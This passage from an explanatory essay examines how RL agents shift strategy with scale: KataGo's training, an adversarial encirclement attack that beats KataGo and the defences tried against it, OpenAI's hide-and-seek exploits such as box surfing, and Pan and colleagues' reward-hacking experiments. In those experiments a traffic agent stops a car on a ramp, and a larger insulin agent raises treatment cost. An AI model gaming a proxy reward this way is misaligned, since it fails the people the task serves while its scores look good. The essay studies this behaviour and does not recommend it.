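The cycle can improve play only in the kinds of positions that come up in self-play, and some hardly ever do. One is the 120th problem in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Early choices have effects as much as 100 moves later, and whole books on the problem have not settled the answer.

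According to Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began as a research project, earlier programs missed many of the key moves. To test whether training on the problem would help, KataGo's developer trained the program for one more week on 28 graphics processors (GPUs). This took at least a third as much computation as the 19-day run that had produced the starting network. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem or from positions that arise in attempts to solve it. The rest were ordinary games, included to preserve the program's general skill.

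KataGo repeatedly found, abandoned and returned to known human variations. It rediscovered the *guzumi*, one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, only in the last few days, so a run half as long would probably have missed it. By the end, it preferred three moves that differed from the best human line. Black wins by three points in the human line, while White wins by one or two in KataGo's. Early human analysis supported the new moves but didn't prove them correct.

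The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that no amount of search could have made up for it. Jane Street doesn't give the search budgets at which the earlier programs failed. The special training made it possible for KataGo to find what seemed to be the right move by searching, but it sometimes still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on that move.

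KataGo also had help with exploration, because many of its games started from positions in human solutions. Nobody told the program which moves people thought best, but if some of those positions came after the *guzumi*, it could have learned the move's value without first choosing to play it. The developer left open whether training from the opening position alone would have explored enough. He also suspected that the problem exposed a general weakness, because Go programs were known to misjudge large fights and unusual shapes.

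### When a longer search chooses worse

With enough search, any such program would play perfectly, but its progress need not be steady. Husna and Müller (2025) tested this in *Analysing KATAGO* with endgame puzzles, where an exact solver can divide the board into independent areas and calculate which moves win. In their 22 original problems, White moves first and can win by half a point with perfect play.

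A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of these problems without any search, and in 74% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose, then fell. A weaker network improved steadily over the same range but reached only about 60%.

Individual puzzles show how this happens. In one, only one move wins. A losing move started with a low prior, but the search gradually gave it more visits, and it had almost all of them after 25,600. The same process promotes the good move in the earlier example, but here the value estimates were wrong. In another puzzle, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued.

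So deeper search sometimes chose worse moves. The set has only 22 problems, though, so each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Husna and Müller also found that KataGo gave winning and losing moves very similar estimates in some positions, which left the choice partly to chance. KataGo did much better on easier endgames. On one set, with 500 visits per move, it kept a winning position against the exact solver in 90.8% of games. Its errors in the puzzles come from close calculations worth half a point, which a professional could easily get wrong too.

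### The encirclement attack

Wang and colleagues found a far larger error. They trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to its weights. During its searches, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned what worked against KataGo rather than against perfect play. It started from a random network and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, then against KataGo with increasingly long searches.

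The first adversary exploited a quirk of the rules. A game ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while a few stray stones still kept KataGo from scoring its largest territory. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which found a different way to win.

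Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, describes a typical game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary plays badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%. From move 20, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join in a ring. From move 74, the adversary encloses the ring from outside over more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It plays elsewhere, and the adversary's next stone makes the capture unavoidable.

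In many games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until just before the capture. In one game, the estimate fell from 91% to below 1% between two of KataGo's turns, rose back above 99%, and changed direction three more times before the ring was captured.

The encirclement adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, or 14% of the computation behind the KataGo network it attacked. An earlier version that used 7.6% already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not safe:

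| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human beyond 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Between the second row and the last, KataGo's search grew about 2,400-fold, while the adversary's win rate fell by 25 percentage points. The win rates in the last two rows come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

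The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions. These positions came from games it lost, so they are harder than a typical position in the attack.

Longer searches helped KataGo in many positions. In ten decisive positions from games against an earlier adversary, it had chosen the wrong move with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found the right move in eight. But the adversary also trained against longer searches. In a sample of its later wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's fatal mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games, so a search had to look further ahead to detect it.

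The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner on a public server. But it had found a general strategy rather than one lucky sequence of moves. Pelrine learned the strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on the same server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

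### Why self-play missed it

Both training processes rewarded winning games of Go and used much the same learning method. They differed mainly in the opponent. KataGo learned to beat a copy of itself that was also learning, while the adversary only had to beat one fixed network. KataGo's training used about seven times as much computation and 56 times as many games, but it left a weakness that the adversary learned to exploit.

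Self-play probably missed the attack because both sides made the same mistake. If KataGo judges a ring of stones to be safe, its copy does too and is unlikely to surround it. Such captures then rarely happen in training, so the mistake is seldom corrected. David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that networks like this have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves, which ordinary games rarely produce. Longer self-play mostly adds more games without these captures.

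The history of KataGo's training supports this. The adversary trained against the strongest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, so the remaining three quarters hadn't removed the weakness. It did not do well against a much smaller, earlier network, which suggests that each stage of training has weaknesses of its own. These weaknesses did not show up in KataGo's rating, which rose with each larger self-play run.

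A training run that used less compute could therefore reveal the problem, but only with a different objective. It also needed the finished KataGo, both as an opponent and to predict its replies, so the attack tested the result of KataGo's training rather than previewing that training on a small scale. Until then, public use had served as the test. People had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness.

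### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an encirclement was already under way. This supplied the examples that self-play had missed, and the original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, with about half the original compute, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

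Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the improved program. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | encirclement | 4,096 | 47% |
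| Same, December 2023 | encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same, May 2024 | encirclement | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | encirclement | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is a different strategy, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack took only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, but it worked less well when KataGo searched for longer.

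For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. As in the hide-and-seek games of the next section, each side's progress forced the other to adapt. KataGo quickly learned to beat each new adversary more than 95% of the time, and its final version could also beat all the earlier adversaries. But the last adversary still learned to beat it, using encirclements that differed so subtly from the previous ones that a human would find them all about equally easy to stop.

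This defence did make KataGo harder to attack. A new adversary, trained without the intermediate rounds and with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original KataGo had been much easier to beat.

The last defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore be poor at recognizing a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players when given enough search, but an adapted adversary still won 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

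Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, and suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. They also suggest using many more kinds of attack, since KataGo needed little computation to learn to resist any fixed one. But the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

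## Hide-and-seek agents: six strategies over hundreds of millions of games

In the nine-round Go experiment, KataGo and its adversary took turns training against each other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI instead let two opposing teams learn at the same time by playing hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes and ramps. Over almost 500 million games, the teams went through six strategies, including one that the researchers hadn't known was possible.

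The arena is a physics simulation, so objects have weight and can collide. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls that can't be moved, and the layout of walls and rooms changes from game to game. An agent can move, turn, and drag boxes and ramps. It can also lock an object in place, and then only its own team can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 moves. For the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. On each of the remaining 144 moves, the hiders get +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose points for going too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so using one helps them only if it changes who can see whom.

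| Strategy | Team | Games played | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early on | hiders flee and seekers pursue |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 million | drag boxes together, or into doorways, and lock them |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | push a ramp against the fort and climb in |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
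| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | climb onto a box and ride it to the fort |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million | lock every box before the seekers can move |

The figures are approximate. The surf defence figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games.

### How to surf on a box

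The boxes are too high to climb from the floor. By this stage the hiders have locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but seekers can still walk up the ramps. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box slides along underneath it. Standing on the box also lets the seeker see over walls.

This wouldn't work in real life. A person who tries to walk forward on top of a box pushes backward on the lid with their feet. If they also hold on to the box and pull it forward, the two forces cancel and the box stays where it is. In the simulation, an agent moves by applying a force directly to its own body, even when it isn't touching the floor, and nothing receives an equal push in the opposite direction. The effect is the same as pulling the agent with a rope from outside. An agent of mass m that holds a box of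 mass M accelerates at

(F − f) / (m + M),

where F is the force it applies to itself and f is the friction between the box and the floor. Whenever F is greater than f, the agent and the box slide away together.

The self-applied force was a simple substitute for legs. On the floor it makes little difference, but box surfing depends on it, so the strategy counts as an exploit of the simulator. It doesn't exploit the reward, because the designers wanted seekers to find hiders, and a surfing seeker does find them. Dharna and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of failure, in which systems either break the intended limits of their environment or game their training signal.

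The agents found other flaws in the simulation too. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* lists several that OpenAI described. Seekers discovered that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air. Hiders learned to get rid of the ramps; Inverse reports that they pushed them through the outer walls at certain angles. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever. In one variant of the game in the paper's appendix, the hiders trapped the seekers instead of hiding from them.

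The penalty for leaving the arena stopped the agents from running endlessly. The published sequence of six strategies therefore depends partly on which loopholes the researchers had closed, and they had left box surfing open.

### Opponents change the task

More training in hide-and-seek gives the agents more practice and also changes what they practise. Suppose a good fort keeps the hiders out of sight for all 144 moves, for a score of +144, but the score falls to 0 if a seeker climbs in halfway through. The hiders could prevent this by locking the ramps first, but suppose this takes so long that in 2% of games they don't finish the fort and score −144. Those unfinished forts reduce the average score by 5.8 points per game, so locking the ramps raises the score overall only if seekers would otherwise climb in during more than 4% of games.

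Training therefore discourages ramp defence while seekers ignore the ramps. Once enough seekers climb them, training rewards ramp defence, even if the hiders are no better at locking things than before. The other team's behaviour changes which strategy is better, whereas in the first section's example of a safe plan and a long one, the agent's own growing reliability did. If a run stops after 50 million games, the hiders never face seekers who climb ramps often enough to make defending them worthwhile.

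The gaps between the strategies fit this account. Ramp defence came only 10 million games after ramp use, probably because hiders could already drag and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. Box surfing took another 270 million games. It requires several actions in the right order, and bringing a box to a locked ramp earns no reward by itself, so the strategy was hard to learn one step at a time.

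OpenAI's researchers call such a sequence of self-made tasks an autocurriculum. To check whether agents would learn as much without opponents, the researchers trained other agents to explore by rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. OpenAI reports that these agents moved objects around in a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This suggests that the shelters resulted from competition, not just from long practice with boxes.

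*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) tests this more directly, in a different game between attackers and defenders. When the researchers stopped one side from learning, the other side's strategies soon stopped developing. When both sides learned, flanking attacks led the defenders to spread out. The attackers responded by advancing in tandem, and the defenders then concentrated their fire. The paper describes a continuous cycle of strategies and counter-strategies rather than progress towards one stable solution.

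*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of self-play, in which agents can adapt too closely to their current opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. One remedy is to keep a pool of past opponents and train most often against the difficult ones. If agents forget a strategy and later relearn it, simply counting changes in strategy would mean counting the relearned strategy as a new discovery. Heinz dealt with the same problem in chess by counting fresh best moves separately from returns to an earlier choice. This is less of a concern for the six hide-and-seek strategies, since each one counters the one before it and none repeats an earlier one.

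Two sides can push each other to adapt even when they aren't direct opponents. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), 32 simulated road users share each scenario, and some are assigned to probe the others. The ordinary drivers adapt even though they get no explicit reward for resisting, so the probing agents must escalate to keep earning their reward.

### Number of games wasn't the only limit

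In the main experiment, each update to the agents' policy used a batch of 64,000 recent stretches of play, each ten moves long. Baker and colleagues varied this number and measured how long the agents took to reach ramp defence. With the full batch they needed 132.3 million games, or about 34 hours of training. (The table gives 110 million, which gives an idea of how approximate the timings are.) Halving the batch to 32,000 made training take longer but barely changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence.

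OpenAI's post adds that this was within "the allotted number of episodes", so longer runs might have succeeded. Even so, the pattern looks more like a threshold than a gradual slowdown. Someone who could run only the two smaller sizes might have concluded that the game had at most three strategies.

Noise probably explains the failure better than a lack of lucky accidents does, because a smaller batch doesn't mean fewer games in which to stumble on a useful action. The random error in an update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 roughly doubles that error. A strategy that helps only slightly at first may then get lost among random changes.

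How far the agents got also depended on the variety of the arenas. When Baker and colleagues randomized less of the layout, they saw only four strategies in some versions and two in others. Sometimes a cruder strategy appeared instead, such as running away while using a box as a shield. A plausible reason is that a fixed layout lets hiders memorize an escape that works every time, so they have less need for a general method.

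The other setting was the input to a second network, which the researchers trained alongside the policy to predict future reward. This network normally received information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When the researchers restricted it to the agent's own view, progress stopped at ramp use. The agents had only their own view in both cases, so whether ramp defence appeared depended on a detail of the training method.

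"A smaller run" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean fewer games, a smaller batch size or less varied arenas, and any of these can keep later strategies from appearing.

### A flat reward curve can hide a new strategy

Developers usually follow training by plotting reward. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so the plot shows only which team is ahead. Suppose the hiders stay out of sight on 70% of moves, for an average reward of 0.4 per move. This might fall to 0.1 when the seekers learn to use ramps and return to 0.4 when the hiders learn to defend against them. Since the two strategies appeared 10 million games apart, a plot with one point every 20 million games could miss both changes. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill need not change the reward at all.

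Ratings such as Elo, which compare agents with their earlier versions, measure improvement better. But as OpenAI points out, we can't tell from a rise in rating whether the agents have adopted a new strategy or refined an old one.

The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, both at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the game. When fort building began, hiders moved and locked far more boxes during preparation. Locked ramps similarly indicate ramp defence, and locked boxes indicate surf defence. The strategies are much easier to see in these measurements than on the reward curve.

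But such statistics work best for behaviour that somebody has already imagined. A record of how far each box moved can't distinguish a seeker riding a box from one dragging it. To detect surfing, researchers would also have to record whether the seeker was standing on the box, which few people would think to do in advance. OpenAI similarly warns that object movement can be ambiguous and that good statistics will become harder to design as environments grow.

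### What the researchers expected

According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies surprised the OpenAI team. They had thought ramp defence would be the last, because it seemed to leave the seekers with no way in. Bowen Baker told Inverse that box surfing was probably what surprised the team most.

Nothing in the first 110 million games would obviously have corrected them. The agents then played another 270 million games without finding a new strategy, about two and a half times as many as in all their earlier training. A cautious researcher might have stopped once the agents had gone as long without a new strategy as they had taken to reach the last one. That rule would have ended the run at 220 million games, 160 million before the next strategy appeared.

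Long plateaus often mean that learning has finished. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play to choose race strategies converged within the first 2,000 of their 12,000 episodes, with no comparable change in the remaining 10,000. That plateau was proportionally longer than the one in hide-and-seek, so length alone doesn't show whether learning has finished. The published hide-and-seek curve ends at about 500 million games, only about 40 million after surf defence, which is far too soon to rule out a seventh strategy.

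How new the strategies were depends on the standard used. Each one after the first was a new kind of behaviour that shorter runs hadn't shown. However, forts and ramps have obvious human precedents and didn't surprise the experts. Box surfing did surprise them and has no human precedent, though mainly because real physics forbids it. Some researchers thought the experiment as a whole was less novel. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods in it, and asked whether it should surprise anyone after AI's successes in Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

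### Repeating the experiment

The charts of object movement average three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Three runs are few for a claim about what training will produce. Even if all three went through the same six strategies, the true share of runs that would do so could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact timings are even less reliable.

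The first four strategies also appeared in a later study, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which used a simpler arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room. Yi Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, worked on both studies. The later study doesn't test the last two strategies, because the hiders need the only box to block the door, which leaves little scope for box surfing.

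Chen and colleagues also reached the fourth strategy with half as many samples as ordinary self-play. They illustrate their method with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row. With ten rounds, random play succeeds about once in 59,049 (3^10) games. But if training starts at the last round and works backwards, each round takes about the same effort, so the total effort grows in proportion to n.

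Nobody can list the stages of hide-and-seek in advance, so the program starts up to 70% of games from saved positions that the agents have already reached. It favours positions where its estimate of the outcome is changing quickly or where its two estimates differ. It often started the hiders inside the room while the agents were learning to build forts, and the seeker next to a wall while they were learning to use the ramp.

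The same approach might have revealed box surfing much earlier. A seeker that starts the game on top of a box only has to grab it and move, so it skips most of the chain of actions that took 270 million games to find. A researcher would choose that starting position only if they suspected that standing on boxes mattered, but a program that picks starting positions by itself could choose it if a seeker had once ended up on a box by accident.

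The whole experiment can also now be run with much less computing power. Shacklett and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game to run thousands of arenas at once on a graphics processor. They estimate that one consumer card could complete the full sequence, about 115 billion moves, in a day and a half, with forts and ramp use appearing in under four hours. They projected these times from simulation speed and preliminary training tests. If the projection holds, a researcher could repeat the experiment dozens of times and measure how much the order and timing of the strategies vary.

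Predictions about which strategies will appear are less reliable when the environment changes than when it is repeated. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly, which makes ramps pointless. They clearly reproduced only chasing and fort building. To get forts, they rewarded hiders for closing off doors and windows and made the arena harder in four steps. Without those steps, hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million moves. The paper reports that forts appeared about ten times sooner than in OpenAI's experiment, but it compares its own count of moves with OpenAI's count of games, each of which lasts 240 moves.

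Flying seekers that hit walls fast enough passed through them, and flying hiders wedged themselves into corners of the boundary to avoid a heavy collision. Neither exploit is on OpenAI's list, so even knowing every exploit from the original game wouldn't have been enough to predict them.

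## Agents trained on faulty rewards: abrupt changes with model size

Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulator, but a flaw in the reward can do more damage. Designers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward while failing the intended task.

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They built nine proxy rewards across four simulated environments and trained networks of different sizes on each. Depending on the environment, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. The agents learned only from the proxy reward, and the researchers then measured the true reward.

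In the traffic environment, the agent drives some of the cars among simulated human drivers. In the pandemic environment, it tightens or relaxes social distancing rules as COVID-19 spreads through a simulated population. Of the other two agents, one doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes and one flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

The proxies have three kinds of fault. Misweighted proxies include the right considerations but give them the wrong importance. Proxies with an ontological fault use a different quantity meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. Proxies with a scope fault measure a quantity over too small an area.

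| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell with size? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too small | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too small | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
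| Pandemic | too little weight on health | misweighting | no | no |
| Pandemic | political cost left out | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | penalty for jerky movement too small | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | surviving without shooting replaces game score | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost of treatment | ontological | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell sharply at some size. Three of the four sharp falls come from the same traffic simulator, so the four aren't all independent evidence. The researchers also designed the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail.

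### Speeding up traffic by stopping a car

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the designers want short commutes but reward the agent for high average speed. These goals can conflict even though they sound interchangeable, as an example with invented round numbers shows.

Suppose 20 cars each have 10 kilometres to travel. Nineteen are on the highway, and the agent drives the twentieth, on the ramp. If it merges, the others brake to make room and all 20 cars average 50 km/h, so everyone arrives in 12 minutes. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 cars travel at 60 km/h and arrive in 10 minutes. The average speed of all 20 cars is then 19 × 60 / 20, or 57 km/h, 7 km/h higher than if the agent merges.

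The average commute depends on how long the stopped car waits. If it takes an hour to arrive, the average is (19 × 10 + 60) / 20, or 12.5 minutes, which is already worse than merging. If it takes two hours, the average is 15.5 minutes. A stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its own speed can't fall below zero, but it can add any amount to the average commute.

Cars controlled by the smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Those controlled by the larger networks stopped and never merged, which raised the average speed but greatly lengthened the average commute. This is a different kind of behaviour, so it counts as a new strategy by that test. It has a rough human precedent, since traffic engineers use signals to hold cars on ramps and keep the highway flowing, but they hold the cars only briefly.

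### The pandemic, insulin and Riverraid agents

In the pandemic environment, the proxy covers health and the economy but leaves out political cost. Pan and colleagues found that the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before infections had spread, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it includes political cost, and people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of an outbreak.

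Whether this policy is a failure depends heavily on how much weight that resentment is given. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a version of the environment in which the missing political term has a weight of 10, the same as infections, while the term that favours lighter restrictions has a weight of 0.1. Omitting the political term may also lead to more than one strategy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses human preferences to correct faulty proxies, describes a policy that keeps lockdowns strict even when infection rates are low.

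The insulin agent did harm by refining what it already did. Its proxy reward was a medical measure of the patient's risk, while its true reward was based on the cost of treatment, which might matter to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, yet the larger network's treatment still cost more. The true reward fell without a sharp transition, as one would expect if the agent was giving more of the same drug.

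Many people would call the safer treatment the better one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the two rewards, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. The agent then saved money by giving too little insulin and let glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. How far the true reward falls therefore depends on whose goals the researchers treat as true.

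In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earn points. The true reward, the game score, rose along with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running, so they survived a long time without shooting but barely played the game. The bug hardly affected the trend with network size, so it could easily go unnoticed in an average over many agents.

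### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues also varied three parts of an agent's search budget other than network size. They varied each in only one environment, so the evidence for these is much more limited.

When a Riverraid agent trained for longer on a proxy reward that penalized jerky movement too little, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward fell. Larger networks had not produced a fall with this proxy, so someone who tested only network size would have called the proxy safe.

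In the traffic environment, rounding the agent's chosen acceleration less coarsely made its actions more precise. In the pandemic environment, testing more of the population gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward fell in both, though only slightly in the pandemic environment. But these results are harder to read as reward hacking, because the proxy reward stayed about the same, and an agent that got better at exploiting it should have earned more.

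None of the three checks produced a phase transition comparable to those seen when network size increased. The claim that strategies change abruptly therefore depends on the experiments with larger networks.

### Why a small gain can change the whole policy

The example of a safe plan and a long one in the first section may explain these abrupt changes. A tiny improvement can make the agent switch plans while its score barely changes, and any harm the score leaves out then appears all at once.

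However, that explanation doesn't quite fit the experiments. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the transitions. An abrupt change in both rewards suggests that the larger networks found a policy that already had the higher proxy reward. In the highway example, the proxy reward is 7 km/h higher for stopping than for merging for any agent that can brake, and even a tiny network can represent "always brake". The small networks may have merged because training never led them to stop.

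*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each corner is a policy that never chooses at random. Any reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

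The cleaning robot from earlier can put things away or hide them under tables. Let x be how often it puts things away and y how often it hides them, each between 0 and 1, so the possible policies form a square. The proxy reward, based on visible clutter, is 2x + y, while the true reward is 2x − y. The robot starts at x = 0.2 and y = 0.2, and training moves it in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

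| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Robot can't put away any more | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first x rises twice as fast as y, and the true reward improves even though the robot is hiding more. Once x reaches its limit, the robot can raise the proxy only by hiding more things, and the true reward falls. In general, the true reward falls along a side if the angle between the directions of the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to that side. Here those angles are about 53 and 27 degrees.

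This decline is gradual because the robot moves smoothly along the side of the square. The next section describes a similarly shaped decline, which occurs when a system draws many answers and keeps the best. A jump appears when the proxy itself changes. If its weight on hiding goes from −0.01 to 0.01, the best policy switches from never hiding things to always hiding them. This cuts the true reward from 2 to 1, while the highest possible proxy reward rises only from 2 to 2.01.

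The geometry therefore confirms that a very small change in the score can completely change which policy is best. But Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial environments where they could calculate the best policy, and they varied how hard the agent optimized, not network size. Larger networks could produce the same kind of jump if they let training reach a corner that it missed with smaller networks, but the paper doesn't test this.

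They found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure mainly shows that the effect is common but not inevitable. They also derived a stopping rule for designers who know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. For the robot, with θ at 53 degrees, the threshold is about 1.8. The gain is 2.2 on the way to the side of the square and 1 along it, so training stops at the side, where the true reward peaks.

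The rule prevented a fall in every experiment but lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the environment. It also needs intermediate points at which it can stop, and a designer who trains one small network and then one a hundred times larger has only the two end points.

### Could the jumps come from the measurements?

One objection, familiar from the first section, is that a harsh metric can make steady gains by larger language models look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), put this as a formula. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token (a word or part of a word) right with probability

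p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so that p rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If the model earns credit only when all L tokens of an answer are correct, its accuracy is about p^L. On a chart whose horizontal axis is the logarithm of N, this stays near zero for long answers and then shoots up.

When OpenAI's GPT-3 models were tested on arithmetic, the same answers showed steady improvement with model size if scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of by exact match. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero got some answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which give either full credit or none.

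The main part of this objection doesn't apply to the faulty-reward experiments, because commute time, treatment cost and the pandemic reward are continuous rather than all-or-nothing. But a continuous measure can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the car on the ramp slows from 50 km/h to 5 in five equal steps, its time for 10 kilometres rises from 12 minutes to 15, 19, 26, 43 and then 120. The last step adds 77 minutes and the first adds less than three, though the speed falls by the same amount each time.

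A gradual slowdown could thus look abrupt on a chart of commute times. It would be much less likely to cause a sudden rise in average speed, which changes in proportion to each car's speed. The rapid rise in the proxy at the transition and the observation that the cars stopped are therefore better evidence of a switch in strategy than the fall in true reward alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that, whatever the metric, small samples give imprecise results and charts with few model sizes make smooth curves look abrupt. Sample size matters here because each policy's reward is an average over a limited number of simulated runs. As for the number of model sizes, Pan and colleagues later used 10 to 23 policies per case to test ways of detecting reward hacking, which suggests roughly how many points their charts had. With 12 sizes spread evenly over a thousandfold range, each network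 is almost twice as large as the one before, so a decline spread over a doubling would look like a single step.

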